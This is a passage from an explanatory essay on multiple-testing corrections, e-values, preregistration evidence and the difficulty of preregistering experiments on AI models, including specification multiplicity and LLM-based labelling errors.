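The exact guarantee is that the FDR is at most (m₀/m) × α if the tests are independent or positively dependent. Positive dependence means, roughly, that a low p-value for a true null hypothesis never makes low p-values elsewhere less likely. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) gives a higher limit for arbitrary dependence, α × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m), which is 14.6% for ten tests at α = 5%. The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure divides α by that sum in advance and so keeps the FDR at or below 5% under any dependence. On the ten p-values it rejects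 only one null hypothesis, no more than Bonferroni does.

Most researchers use the plain Benjamini-Hochberg procedure and hope that dependence between tests does little harm. Goeman's simulation of 200 correlated tests gives some support for this. The FDR stayed below 5% even for two-sided tests, which count deviations in either direction and don't satisfy the positive dependence condition.

The guarantee covers the average over many repetitions of a study, and a single list of findings can be much worse than that average. If all ten null hypotheses are true, the procedure usually rejects none of them, but up to 5% of the time it rejects at least one, and then every finding on the list is false. The guarantee also doesn't apply to whichever finding a researcher picks from the list to write about.

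### Getting some power back

The factor m₀/m, the share of null hypotheses that are true, makes the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure stricter than necessary when many effects are real. If half the null hypotheses are false, a researcher who sets the false discovery rate at 5% gets a rate of 2.5%. Statisticians have long tried to make the procedure less strict in such cases, but most of their methods sometimes reject fewer hypotheses than the original procedure.

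Xu, Fischer and Ramdas (2025), in *Bringing closure to FDR control*, found a general way to describe every procedure that controls the FDR, and used it to show that the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure can be improved without losing FDR control. *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) recounts that whether the same was true of Benjamini-Hochberg remained an open problem. Goeman solved it in 2026 with a closed BH procedure, which never rejects fewer hypotheses than Benjamini-Hochberg and is valid under the same positive dependence condition. When some p-values are far below their thresholds, the closed procedure loosens the thresholds for later ones. On the ten p-values, it rejects six null hypotheses instead of five, adding the one with p = 0.041.

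On six datasets that statisticians often use as examples, closed BH made up to 9% more discoveries than Benjamini-Hochberg at the 5% level. For one set of 7,128 hypotheses, the number rose from 1,249 to 1,275. These gains are modest and mostly go to researchers who already have many findings. When Benjamini-Hochberg rejects no hypotheses, closed BH also rejects none.

When tests overlap heavily, a researcher can recover power by measuring the overlap. The minP method shuffles the data to break any real link, reruns every analysis, and records the smallest p-value. Repeating this many times shows how small that p-value tends to be when there is nothing to find, and the researcher compares the smallest p-value from the real data with those results. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* applies this method to forking paths, using simulated patients whose oxygen levels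 had no association with complications after surgery. When each dataset was analysed in 48 defensible ways, at least one analysis was significant in 70% to 76% of datasets, depending on sample size. That is roughly the rate for 23 to 28 independent tests, so dividing the threshold by 48 is stricter than necessary. The minP method held the rate at 5%, but it only works if the researcher can list all the analyses.

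### E-values

All of these procedures start from p-values, which can be unreliable when researchers decide as they go whether to collect more data. An e-value is another measure of evidence against a null hypothesis, and its expected value is at most 1 if the null is true. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis testing with e-values*, explain it as a bet. A sceptic pays one dollar for a contract that pays E dollars once the data are in, where E is the e-value. Someone who believes the null should be willing to sell this contract, because they expect to pay out no more than a dollar. If the sceptic ends up with 50 dollars, the null looks doubtful.

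The earlier coin landed heads 15 times in 20 flips. A sceptic who suspects that it lands heads 70% of the time can bet so that each head multiplies their money by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 and each tail multiplies it by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If the coin is fair, these multipliers average to exactly 1, so the bet is fair. After 15 heads and 5 tails, a starting dollar has become 1.4¹⁵ × 0.6⁵, or about $12.10.

An e-value is never negative and averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. By Markov's inequality, it then reaches 20 or more at most 5% of the time, so rejecting the null hypothesis only when the e-value is at least 20 keeps the false positive rate at or below 5%. The coin's e-value of 12.1 is too low to reject, although its p-value of 0.041 was significant.

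In exchange for this strictness, the sceptic can keep going. Suppose that a colleague finds the result promising, flips the coin another 20 times, and gets 14 heads. On its own that run has a p-value of 0.115 and an e-value of 5.2. Multiplying the two e-values gives about 63, well past 20. The colleague only made the second run because of what happened in the first, but the product is still valid. Whatever the first run showed, the second bet can't be expected to make money if the coin is fair:

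E[E₁ × E₂] = E[E₁ × E(E₂ | first run)] ≤ E[E₁] ≤ 1

The sceptic can check the total after every flip and stop when it looks good. If the coin is fair, the chance that the total ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 5%. By contrast, a researcher who recalculates an ordinary p-value after every flip will eventually see one below 0.05.

In another example from Ramdas and Wang's book, a coin lands heads seven times in eight flips, with the only tail on the third flip. If the researcher had planned to flip eight times, the p-value is 0.035. If the plan was to stop after five heads in a row, the same flips give 0.078. Someone who receives the data without the plan can't tell which p-value is right. The e-value for a suspected 70% chance of heads is 6.3 under either plan. It still requires an honest record from the first flip onwards, because throwing away some early tails invalidates an e-value just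 as it invalidates a p-value.

Wang and Ramdas designed the e-BH procedure for testing many hypotheses at once. Given m null hypotheses, it sorts their e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least m/(kα), and rejects the k hypotheses with the largest e-values. If m₀ of the null hypotheses are true, the FDR is at most (m₀/m) × α under any dependence between the e-values. The proof is short. If the procedure makes R rejections, each rejected hypothesis has an e-value of at least m/(αR), so 1/R is at most α/m times that e-value. The share of false positives is the sum of 1/R over the true null hypotheses that the procedure rejects, so it is at most α/m times the sum of the e-values of all the true null hypotheses. Each of these e-values has an expected value of at most 1, so the expected share of false positives, which is the FDR, is at most (m₀/m)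 × α.

e-BH sets high thresholds. With ten hypotheses, a single rejection takes an e-value of 200, and five rejections take five e-values of at least 40. A simple formula for converting a p-value into an e-value is 1/√p − 1, which turns 0.001 into about 31. After this conversion, e-BH rejects none of the ten null hypotheses. Wang and Ramdas acknowledge that e-BH usually has less power than Benjamini-Hochberg if the e-values are only converted p-values. e-BH has an advantage when the data arrive over time or the tests depend on each other in unknown ways, but even then the loss of power can be substantial. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied e-BH to automated searches for behaviour patterns in AI models, and the searches made 36% fewer true discoveries on average.

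### How much power does a correction cost?

If a study has 80% power to detect an effect at the 5% threshold, using a two-sided test based on the normal distribution, then running more tests and applying the Bonferroni correction lowers the power for that effect. The last column shows how many times more data the study would need to get back to 80%.

| Tests | Threshold for each | Power with the same data | Data needed for 80% power |
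| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.05 | 80% | 1× |
| 10 | 0.005 | 50% | 1.7× |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 25% | 2.4× |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 10% | 3.1× |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000005 | 0.4% | 5.0× |

Correcting for a very large number of tests leaves a researcher little chance of detecting a real effect unless they can collect more data. Going from one test to a million requires only five times as much data to keep the same power, because the tails of the normal distribution thin out so quickly.

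Controlling the FDR loses fewer true findings than a Bonferroni correction does. Without a correction, the laboratory described earlier, with 1,000 hypotheses and 80% power, got 80 true findings and 45 false ones. With Bonferroni it would get about 10 true findings and almost certainly no false ones. With Benjamini-Hochberg, which controls the FDR, it would get about 39 true findings and two false ones, assuming independent tests.

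### One in millions

Some fields use a fixed threshold. Geneticists who scan the whole genome for variants associated with a disease require a p-value below 5 in 100 million. This is 0.05 divided by one million, a Bonferroni correction for a million tests. A scan may cover many more variants than that, but people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so in populations of European ancestry the common variants amount to roughly a million independent tests. Earlier studies tested a few candidate genes at a time with much looser thresholds, and many of the associations they reported failed to replicate.

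Particle physicists claim a discovery only at five sigma, meaning that the signal is five standard deviations above the level expected from background noise. Noise alone would produce such a signal about once in 3.5 million tries. The standard is this strict partly because physicists search across a wide range of possible masses and a chance bump could appear at any of them, which they call the look-elsewhere effect. They have also seen many three-sigma and four-sigma signals disappear, and they want a margin for mistakes in their models of the detector.

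A 2015 result from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, shows why physicists are careful. The ATLAS detector recorded a bump at a mass of 750 GeV. Its significance was above three sigma at that mass, but only about two sigma after allowing for all the masses searched, and it vanished when more data came in 2016. A five-sigma threshold doesn't protect against faulty equipment. In 2011 the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos travelling faster than light at six sigma, and the main cause was a loose cable.

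### The case against adjustment

Some researchers think nobody should make these corrections. Kenneth Rothman, the founding editor of the journal *Epidemiology*, argued in 1990 that multiple comparisons need no adjustment. *Frequentist versus Bayesian approaches to multiple testing* calls this position extreme. *A comprehensive review of methodologies and application to use the real-world data* summarizes Rothman's objection: adjustment assumes a "universal null hypothesis" in which chance explains everything, while science assumes that nature follows laws we can discover. Perneger (1998), in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, objects that the correction addresses whether all the null hypotheses are true at once, which researchers rarely want to know.

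This objection is wrong about the guarantee. The derivations above hold for any m₀, so Bonferroni and Holm limit false positives whether all or only some of the null hypotheses are true. Null effects also exist in a universe governed by laws; for example, a disease can have discoverable causes while most of the genome is unrelated to it.

Perneger's main objection, which is a better one, is that the meaning of a finding shouldn't depend on how many other tests someone ran. A doctor who runs one test and gets p = 0.0052 has a significant result. If the doctor also runs nine unrelated tests, that result is no longer significant after a Bonferroni correction, although the data haven't changed.

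The other tests may have changed why we are hearing about this result. If the doctor would have reported whichever of ten p-values was smallest, that p-value would be 0.0052 or lower 5.1% of the time even if none of the effects were real. The other nine tests matter because each was another chance to get a reportable result. But if the ten tests answer separate questions, and the doctor reports every answer to someone who asked that question, there is no selection and Perneger is right. Each reader can then take the p-value at face value, though about one in 20 of the readers whose null hypothesis is true will be misled.

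Perneger recommends that researchers simply describe which tests they ran and why. This would let readers make their own corrections, and it is good practice whatever one thinks of Bonferroni. But it requires a complete list of tests, which a researcher on a forking path can't provide.

Both critics also object that adjustment makes researchers miss real effects. The power calculations confirm this, and whether it matters depends on how harmful each kind of error is. *The Impact of COVID-19 on Mortality in Italy*, which discusses the epidemiologist Sander Greenland's case against automatic adjustment, gives the example of an airport metal detector. Making the detector less sensitive because it scans thousands of passengers would reduce false alarms, but a missed weapon is much worse than a needless search.

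### Which tests belong together?

The FWER and the FDR both apply to a set of tests, which statisticians call a family. No theorem determines which tests belong in a family, and that choice can matter more than the choice of correction.

Suppose the researcher with the ten p-values includes ten more tests, all with p-values above 0.05. Benjamini-Hochberg now rejects one null hypothesis instead of five. If the researcher instead adds 20 tests of effects already known to be real, with p-values near zero, the procedure rejects six of the original ten. Anyone who can choose which tests to include after seeing the results can therefore undo much of the correction by leaving out failures or adding easy successes.

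*Adjusting for multiple testing* (2001) gives the most useful rule I know of, which is that confirmatory studies need a correction whenever several tests are combined into one final conclusion. Under this rule, the family depends on a decision that someone can name in advance. The regulator's ten drug outcomes form a family if success on any one is enough. If the drug has to succeed on all ten, no correction is needed, because a drug that does nothing for one of the outcomes has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and so at most a 5% chance of approval.

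Researchers who rank their hypotheses in advance can also avoid dividing the threshold. They test each hypothesis in that order at the full 5% and stop at the first nonsignificant result. A false positive can occur only if the first true null hypothesis in the order gives a significant result, so the FWER is at most 5%, however the tests depend on each other. However, a nonsignificant result near the top prevents all the hypotheses below it from being tested.

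The rule is less helpful for exploratory studies, which may not lead to any particular decision. Some statisticians want corrections in these studies because so many associations will be spurious, while others think it makes little sense to correct when nobody can say what the full set of tests is. Even trials with clear outcomes often don't follow the advice. *Prevalence of Multiplicity and Appropriate Adjustments Among Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trials* reports that 85 of 300 trials (28.3%) adjusted for multiplicity in all their primary analyses.

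### Shrinking the estimates instead

In *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (2009; journal version 2012), Gelman, Hill and Yajima propose replacing adjustment altogether with a multilevel model that treats the groups as related. They rarely believe that an effect is exactly zero, so they don't worry much about rejecting true null hypotheses, but they do worry about getting an effect's direction wrong or badly exaggerating its size. A Bonferroni correction widens the margin of error around each estimate without changing the estimate, while a multilevel model changes the estimate itself.

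In the simplest version, the true effects in different groups vary around an average μ with standard deviation σ_θ, and each group's measured effect y has a standard error σ_y. The model's estimate for a group is a weighted average of the two:

estimate = (μ/σ_θ² + y/σ_y²) / (1/σ_θ² + 1/σ_y²)

The noisier the measurement, the more the model pulls it toward the average. Gelman and colleagues illustrate this with a study of coaching for the SAT, an American university admissions test, in eight schools. One school's raw estimate was a gain of 28 points, with a standard error of 15, and the model reduced it to 11. The model raised another school's estimate from −3 to 6.

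Shrinkage also makes differences between groups less significant. It multiplies the usual z-score, the difference divided by its standard error, by 1/√(1 + σ_y²/σ_θ²). If each group's standard error (σ_y) is 10 points and the standard deviation of the true effects (σ_θ) is 5, this factor is 0.45, so a difference needs a raw z-score of about 4.4 to be significant, instead of 1.96. If σ_θ is 30 points, the factor is 0.95 and the z-score barely changes. The correction is thus stricter when the groups appear to differ less, and the number of comparisons doesn't enter the formula.

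Gelman and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated versions of the school study, with true effects that varied by 5 points. There are 28 possible comparisons between the eight schools. The conventional analysis found at least one significant difference in 47% of the simulations, and only 63% of its significant differences had the right sign. The multilevel model found at least one in 5% of the simulations, and 89% of its significant differences had the right sign. The test favoured the multilevel model because the simulated effects came from the same bell-shaped distribution that the model assumes. If seven schools had no effect and one had a very large one, the model could shrink its estimate of that large effect too much.

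Multilevel models can be less cautious than fixed corrections. When Gelman and colleagues compared average mathematics scores between American states, where the true differences are large, their model supported more confident claims than the official analysis, which used an FDR correction. A fixed correction makes real differences harder to detect because it guards against false positives, even when the null hypotheses are obviously false, as they are here.

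They concede that a conventional correction can be reasonable when true effects are close to zero. Their example is a study reporting that very attractive parents have more daughters, with a p-value of 0.015. They count 20 comparisons the researcher could have made, which lowers the significance threshold to 0.0025 under a Bonferroni correction, so the result is no longer significant. They still prefer a model that uses the existing knowledge that sex ratios vary very little. Such a model put the probability that attractive parents have more daughters at only 58%.

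The claim in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons* depends on researchers fitting a multilevel model to all the comparisons, which most don't do. In a later blog post, *In one of life's horrible ironies, I wrote a paper*, Gelman cites that title alongside the forking-paths paper and admits that he now spends a lot of time worrying about multiple comparisons. The two papers are compatible because a multilevel model shrinks only the comparisons that a researcher puts into it, and on a forking path most comparisons never enter the model.

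## Does preregistration reduce false findings?

Preregistration addresses the untested comparisons on a forking path by preventing researchers from choosing between comparisons after seeing the data. Researchers publish a dated plan of their hypotheses and analysis beforehand, then run that analysis whatever the data look like. The practice is spreading in psychology but is still uncommon. Lee (2026) reports in *How effective is AI for evaluating open science practices?* that about 3% of papers used it in 2014–2017 and 13% in 2022.

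### How a plan restores the error rate

In Gelman and Loken's notation, preregistration turns T(y; φ(y)), a test chosen in light of the data, back into T(y; φ), a test fixed in advance. Suppose the researcher studying the useless exam course registers a test of the men. That test gives a false positive 5% of the time, compared with 9.75% for a researcher who chooses the group after looking at the data. If the women show the bigger difference, the researcher can still report it as an exploratory finding. But if the course did help women and not men, the registered test would miss it.

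A preregistered plan can also have branches, such as a different test if the scores are very skewed. The choice of test still depends on the data, but it follows a rule published in advance, so anyone can simulate the whole procedure on data with no effect and see how often it gives a significant result.

Preregistration doesn't correct for the number of tests in the plan, so a researcher who registers ten tests still needs a correction as well.

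Preregistration leaves many false findings even when it works perfectly. In the laboratory with 1,000 hypotheses and 80% power, the false discovery rate would be 52% if forking paths raised the false-positive rate to 9.75%. Preregistration would only bring the false discovery rate back down to 36%.

### Registered reports

A plain preregistration commits only the researcher, and only loosely. Journals can still reject papers with null results, and researchers can leave those results unpublished. The Berkeley Initiative for Transparency in the Social Sciences (BITSS) looked at more than 5,000 hypotheses in the American Economic Association's trial registry. BITSS's *Research-grade AI* reports that the team could trace only 42% of them to public results eight or nine years later. Some of the trials may never have been run, but the missing results are probably not a random sample.

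In a registered report, the researcher submits the introduction and methods to a journal before collecting the data, so reviewers can still ask for changes to the plan. If the journal accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the study whatever the results, as long as the researcher carries it out as agreed. The format therefore addresses both the selection of analyses and the selection of studies for publication. This makes it a stronger safeguard than preregistration alone, but it also makes it hard to tell which part of the format is responsible for any reduction in false findings.

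### Heart trials before and after 2000

A 1997 law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where American researchers name a trial's primary outcome, the main measure for judging whether the treatment worked. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials from before and after the registry came into use. All tested drugs or supplements for heart disease and were funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 published before 2000, none had been registered before publication, and 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. All 25 published from 2000 onwards had been registered, and only 2 (8%) showed a benefit.

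In 12 of the 25 later trials, some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome showed a significant benefit. If the researchers had been free to pick an outcome afterwards, between 48% and 56% of these trials could have reported a success, depending on how many of the 12 were also among the 2 that succeeded on their primary outcome. That is close to the 57% from before 2000. Switching outcomes could therefore have produced the whole difference between the two periods, though this doesn't prove that the earlier researchers did so.

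Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. Comparing a drug with an existing treatment instead of a placebo makes a benefit harder to show, but later trials were no more likely to do this. Publication bias is also an unlikely explanation, since nearly all trials this large get published. Kaplan and Irvin could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add. The NHLBI had also become directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, and it may have chosen to fund questions with more uncertain answers.

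The type of outcome changed too. In the paper's list of trials, about half of the earlier ones (16 of 30) measured something like blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. The rest counted events such as deaths, heart attacks and strokes, which are harder to prevent. But this change can't fully explain the decline, because successes also fell among the trials that counted events, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

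A bigger problem is that every trial in one period was registered and no trial in the other was, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the drop. Also, 18 of the 25 registered trials started before the registry opened to the public in 2000, so they were already under way when researchers registered them. Registration could still have fixed their primary outcomes before anyone knew the results, but not before the trials began. Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the drop. I think it probably caused some of it, mainly because of the 12 trials with benefits on other outcomes.

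### Positive results in psychology

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. The first hypothesis in each was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% can't be an accurate success rate. Even if every hypothesis in those papers had been true, the tests would have needed 96% power to confirm that many, and most psychology studies have much less. The 44% is believable, because tests with 80% power and a 5% significance threshold would produce about that rate if about half of the hypotheses were true.

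The difference between the two figures doesn't measure the effect of preregistration. Some of it comes from journals accepting studies before the results are known, and Scheel and colleagues suggest that less publication bias, less inflated false-positive rates, or both may contribute. The hypotheses may also differ, because many early registered reports were attempts to replicate older findings, and researchers are more likely to replicate a finding they doubt.

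Evidence on plain preregistration is less encouraging. The psychologist Luke Conway, a critic of the practice, has emphasized a comparison between 193 preregistered psychology studies and 193 similar ones that were not, and discusses it again in *I've Read the Evidence People Sent Me In Favor of Preregistration* (2026). The preregistered studies had all earned a badge or a cash prize for preregistering, and none was a registered report. The researchers matched each preregistered study with a paper from the same year that cited much of the same literature.

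| | Preregistered | Not preregistered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of positive results | 69% | 68% |
| Average effect size (as a correlation) | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Sample size based on a power analysis | 55% | 23% |
| Median sample size | 216 | 116 |

The differences in the first two rows could easily be due to chance, but those in the last two are much too large for that. So preregistered studies were better planned, but they did not report fewer positive results. Two earlier comparisons did find fewer positive results in preregistered studies (64% against 79%, and 48% against 66%), but both counted registered reports as preregistered studies. These results suggest that a journal's promise to publish does more to reduce the share of positive results than the plan alone.

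This evidence doesn't show that plain preregistration does nothing, because the share of positive results is a poor measure of false findings. Both good design and p-hacking can produce positive results. Suppose half of all hypotheses are true. In ordinary studies, researchers detect 50% of the real effects, and flexible analysis gives them false positives for 30% of the false hypotheses, so 40% of their results are positive. Now suppose preregistration cuts the false-positive rate to 5% and samples grow from 116 to 216, which would raise power from 50% to about 76%. The share of positive results is still about 40%, but the false discovery rate has fallen from 38% to 6%.

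The researchers checked for this, and adjusting for sample size made no difference, so larger samples probably aren't masking a big effect. But the comparison was imprecise, with a 99% confidence interval of about 55% to 79% for the share of positive results in preregistered studies. Each study's researchers also chose whether to preregister, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how careful they already were.

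### The retracted success story

In September 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted a study that had seemed to show the benefits of preregistration and other rigorous practices. The study, published by Protzko and colleagues in November 2023, examined 16 new findings from laboratories that used large samples, open methods and preregistration. It put their replication rate at 86%, well above the 30% to 70% in some other projects, according to a news story, *Scientific rigor proponents retract paper on benefits of scientific rigor*. The journal retracted the study partly because the researchers had not preregistered the analyses behind the main claim, although the paper stated that they had.

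Bak-Coleman and Devezer had prompted the inquiry with a critique, *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*. They pointed out that the project had originally set out to study whether merely investigating an effect changes it, not whether effects replicate. The researchers had therefore chosen an outcome with knowledge of the data and presented it as planned, which is what preregistration is meant to prevent.

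Even if the analysis had been registered, the 86% would not have shown that these practices work. The study had no comparison group of laboratories working without them, and the projects with lower rates had tested different findings. The laboratories had also first tested their hypotheses in pilot studies, which may have filtered out effects that were hard to reproduce. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for the journal's inquiry, looked for the pilots' preregistrations, which the paper also claimed existed, and found only a handful (*Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, 2024). She also found that the paper was inconsistent about which effects counted as the original discoveries, so it was unclear what the 86% was a percentage of.

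The retraction removes one piece of evidence for preregistration but adds none against it. It also shows that readers can put little trust in a paper's claim to be preregistered if nobody reads the plan. The head of the Center for Open Science, a leading promoter of preregistration, was one of the paper's authors, and the problem still got through peer review.

### Do researchers follow their plans?

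Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked whether the first papers to earn a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*, published between 2015 and 2017, had followed their plans. They set aside 11 of the 38 plans, four because they couldn't establish which document was the final plan and seven because the plan lacked basic details, usually the statistical analysis. Of the remaining 27 studies, only two followed the plan in every respect, one disclosed all its deviations, and 24 left at least one deviation unmentioned.

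Many of these deviations were harmless. One team planned to test 80 children, recruited 81 by mistake and disclosed the error. Others are more worrying because they are classic forking paths. In 12 of the 27 studies, the researchers departed from their planned rules for excluding participants without fully disclosing it, and in 13 they did the same with the statistical analysis. Claesen and colleagues did not count a deviation when the plan was too vague to tell whether one had occurred, so the true number may be higher.

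Almost ten years later, the same journal had similar rates of deviation and nondisclosure. The Institute for Replication, which organises teams to check published research, had teams write 67 reports on 64 articles that *Psychological Science* published in 2024 and 2025. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026), in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, found that 50 of the 67 reports covered at least one preregistered study. In 42 of those 50 (84%), the original researchers had departed from their plan, and in 17 of the 42 (40%) they disclosed none of their deviations. The figures in the earlier check were 93% and 36%. The two projects counted deviations differently, so the small changes mean little, but there is no sign that disclosure has improved.

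More than 90% of the plans named the hypotheses, the primary outcome, the sample size, the statistical model and the rules for excluding data. But only a little over half listed the control variables, and fewer than half described how the researchers would clean the data. Such gaps matter because freedom over a single control variable more than doubled the false-positive rate in the simulations by Simmons and colleagues. Fewer than 10% of the plans specified a correction for multiple hypotheses, although a study with one primary outcome may not need one.

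Reviewers could catch undisclosed deviations by comparing the paper with the plan, but this is slow and they seem to avoid it. *RegCheck* (2026) presents a tool that uses language models to do part of the comparison. Its developers think some authors don't know they have deviated, because checking is tedious for them too. Clemens and Mahajan (2026), in *The Utility of AI Tools in Auditing Adherence to Pre-Analysis Plans*, examine using AI to audit adherence to the detailed plans common in economics. An easy check would be most useful for catching undisclosed deviations. It could not fix a vague plan, because a paper can't contradict something the plan never specified.

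### Does valid inference need a plan?

Some critics object to preregistration itself, not just to how researchers use it. *The Case for Formal Methodology in Scientific Reform* (Devezer et al., 2021) argues that inference can be valid without a plan, and even after looking at the data, as long as the analysis takes into account how the data were used. In the exam course example, suppose that the researcher tests whichever sex shows the larger difference, gets p = 0.03, and reports having chosen the sex this way. The chance that the smaller of two independent p-values is 0.03 or below is 1 − 0.97², or 5.9%, so the correct p-value is 0.059. The researcher can calculate this without having preregistered the test.

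A p-value can be valid without preregistration, but a researcher whose choice of analysis depended on the data often can't list the other tests they might have run. A dated plan records the planned tests so that the researcher and everyone else can check them. In practice, preregistration is often the easiest way to make a p-value believable.

The defence in *Promises and Pitfalls of Preregistration* (2024) is compatible with this. It compares selective reporting to a marksman who shoots at a wall and then draws the target around a cluster of holes. The fit between the holes and the target is no evidence of the marksman's aim, and a good account of evidence has to reflect that. Devezer and colleagues also want researchers to account for the selection, and the practical disagreement is over whether to trust them to do it afterwards.

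Szollosi and colleagues (2020) argue in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* that a statistical test is informative about a theory only if the theory clearly implies the result, and that preregistration does nothing to ensure this. If Petersen and colleagues had registered their exact test of arm size and politics, a significant result would have been better evidence of a pattern in the data, but still weak support for a theory that also fits several other patterns.

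Most defenders accept this and reply that preregistration was never meant to produce good theories. *Preregistration is a floor, not a ceiling* (2024), a post on Gelman's blog, calls it a great idea that doesn't solve the problems of science, and notes that plenty of excellent work is not preregistered. Writing a plan can still improve a study's design. *Why I like preregistration* (2025), on the same blog, recommends simulating data beforehand to see whether the planned analysis can recover the quantities of interest, which forces researchers to think about how large the effect could be. They could also do this without registering anything, so it is an argument for planning rather than for preregistration itself.

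Whether journals should require preregistration is a separate question. The political scientist Rose McDermott (2022), in *Breaking free*, opposes a requirement because preregistration is neither necessary nor sufficient for good research. That is also true of most safeguards, including peer review, so it doesn't settle the question. A better reason for caution is that a requirement could burden researchers who would benefit little from it. Speakers at a psychology conference described in *Don't Interfere with my Art* suggested that researchers who build models by exploring data may gain little from preregistering.

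Conway goes further and questions whether there was ever a problem to solve. He thinks the case for preregistration depends on the belief that decades of psychology can't be trusted, and that reformers have exaggerated this into a moral panic, though he accepts that preregistration can play a small but important role. His doubts are hard to sustain given the results of a large project published in April 2026. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* repeated the tests of 274 positive claims from papers published between 2009 and 2018, and 151 of them (55.1%) held up. A failed replication doesn't prove that the original claim was false, since an effect may be real but smaller than first reported. But a literature in which nearly half of positive claims fail a well-powered repeat has a serious problem with selection, exaggeration or both.

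Conway's stronger argument is that preregistration hasn't passed a manipulation check, the test of whether a treatment changed what it was supposed to change. If most researchers depart from their plans and many don't disclose it, preregistration doesn't restore the 5% error rate the way it should in theory. Some reformers respond that the evidence can't settle the question. Daniël Lakens, a prominent defender of preregistration who co-wrote the registered-reports comparison, has written that he doesn't expect evidence to convince him that reform is improving science, and that this isn't a problem. The political scientist Kevin Munger criticises him for this position.

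Lakens has a point about the logic. The 5% false-positive rate of a test fixed in advance can be proved without an experiment, as can the Bonferroni correction. But the proof applies only if researchers follow the plan, and the evidence on that so far is discouraging. Researchers could also test, at least roughly, whether preregistered findings are more often true, by repeating a large sample of preregistered studies and similar ordinary ones and comparing how many replicate. That would be much more informative than counting positive results, although researchers who preregister may be more careful than those who don't.

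## Can experiments on AI models be preregistered?

Preregistration protects a study only if researchers file the plan before they have any data. Experiments on AI models often fail to meet this condition, because anyone can query a released model at any time. A researcher could try 50 versions of an experiment in an afternoon, keep the one that gave the desired result, register it, and run it again the next day. The plan would be correctly dated and the result would probably repeat, but the plan would offer no protection because the researcher had already seen the data.

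Researchers who study people could run a secret pilot study before preregistering, but recruiting participants is slow and expensive. With a language model, another attempt takes seconds and costs pennies. The economist John Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that it is hard to see the benefit of preregistering an experiment that takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar. Vaccaro (2026) draws the opposite conclusion in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, because time and money used to limit how widely researchers could search, and something has to replace that limit. Vaccaro is right that a new limit is needed, but an ordinary preregistration may not provide one.

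### 2,430 versions of one experiment

Vaccaro lists about 30 choices a researcher can adjust until the expected result appears. They include the prompt's wording, the model version, and sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are. The researcher also decides whether to retry when the model refuses, how to turn its text into data (parsing), and how to score the result.

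These choices multiply. Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to let an estimate drift toward a number one has just seen. The experiment used nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers:

9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 specifications

On the index Vaccaro used, zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The 2,430 results ranged from below zero to above 1. A researcher could have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse of anchoring, and could even have found three models from different companies that gave the same result.

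Some of this spread is probably real, since a model may anchor on one question and not on another. It would be a mistake to report the result of one specification as a fact about language models in general. Even if no model anchored, testing every specification at the 5% threshold would give about 120 significant results on average.

### LLM hacking

Many researchers now use large language models (LLMs) to label data, such as sorting thousands of political speeches by topic before comparing parties. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues measured how often the choice of model and prompt leads to a wrong conclusion. They call this LLM hacking, whether it is deliberate or accidental. Unlike p-hacking, LLM hacking changes the data themselves, so a researcher can do both.

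One study repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and five to seven prompts per task. It tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, once with the models' labels and once with reference labels, which mostly came from people. It counted a conclusion based on a model's labels as wrong when it disagreed with the conclusion based on the reference labels.

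The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the reference labels. Labels from GPT-4o, the most reliable model, produced a significant result for 26% of the hypotheses without a difference. Where there was a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4%. Some of the false positives may be real effects that went undetected because there were too few reference labels, although Baumann and colleagues found their estimates changed little when they allowed for this.

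Deliberate hacking was much easier. For 94.4% of the hypotheses without a difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant result. This was still true for 69.7% with only the seven best models. A reviewer who saw only the chosen combination would have no reason to object.

Labelling more texts doesn't solve the problem, because a model that misreads one party's style will misread it in every speech. Messing (2026) found in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that ordinary 95% confidence intervals become less likely to contain the right answer as the data grow, because the intervals shrink while the error from the choice of model and prompt does not. Averaging over several models and prompts helps, and in Messing's data it reduced the scope for gaming a benchmark by about 43%.

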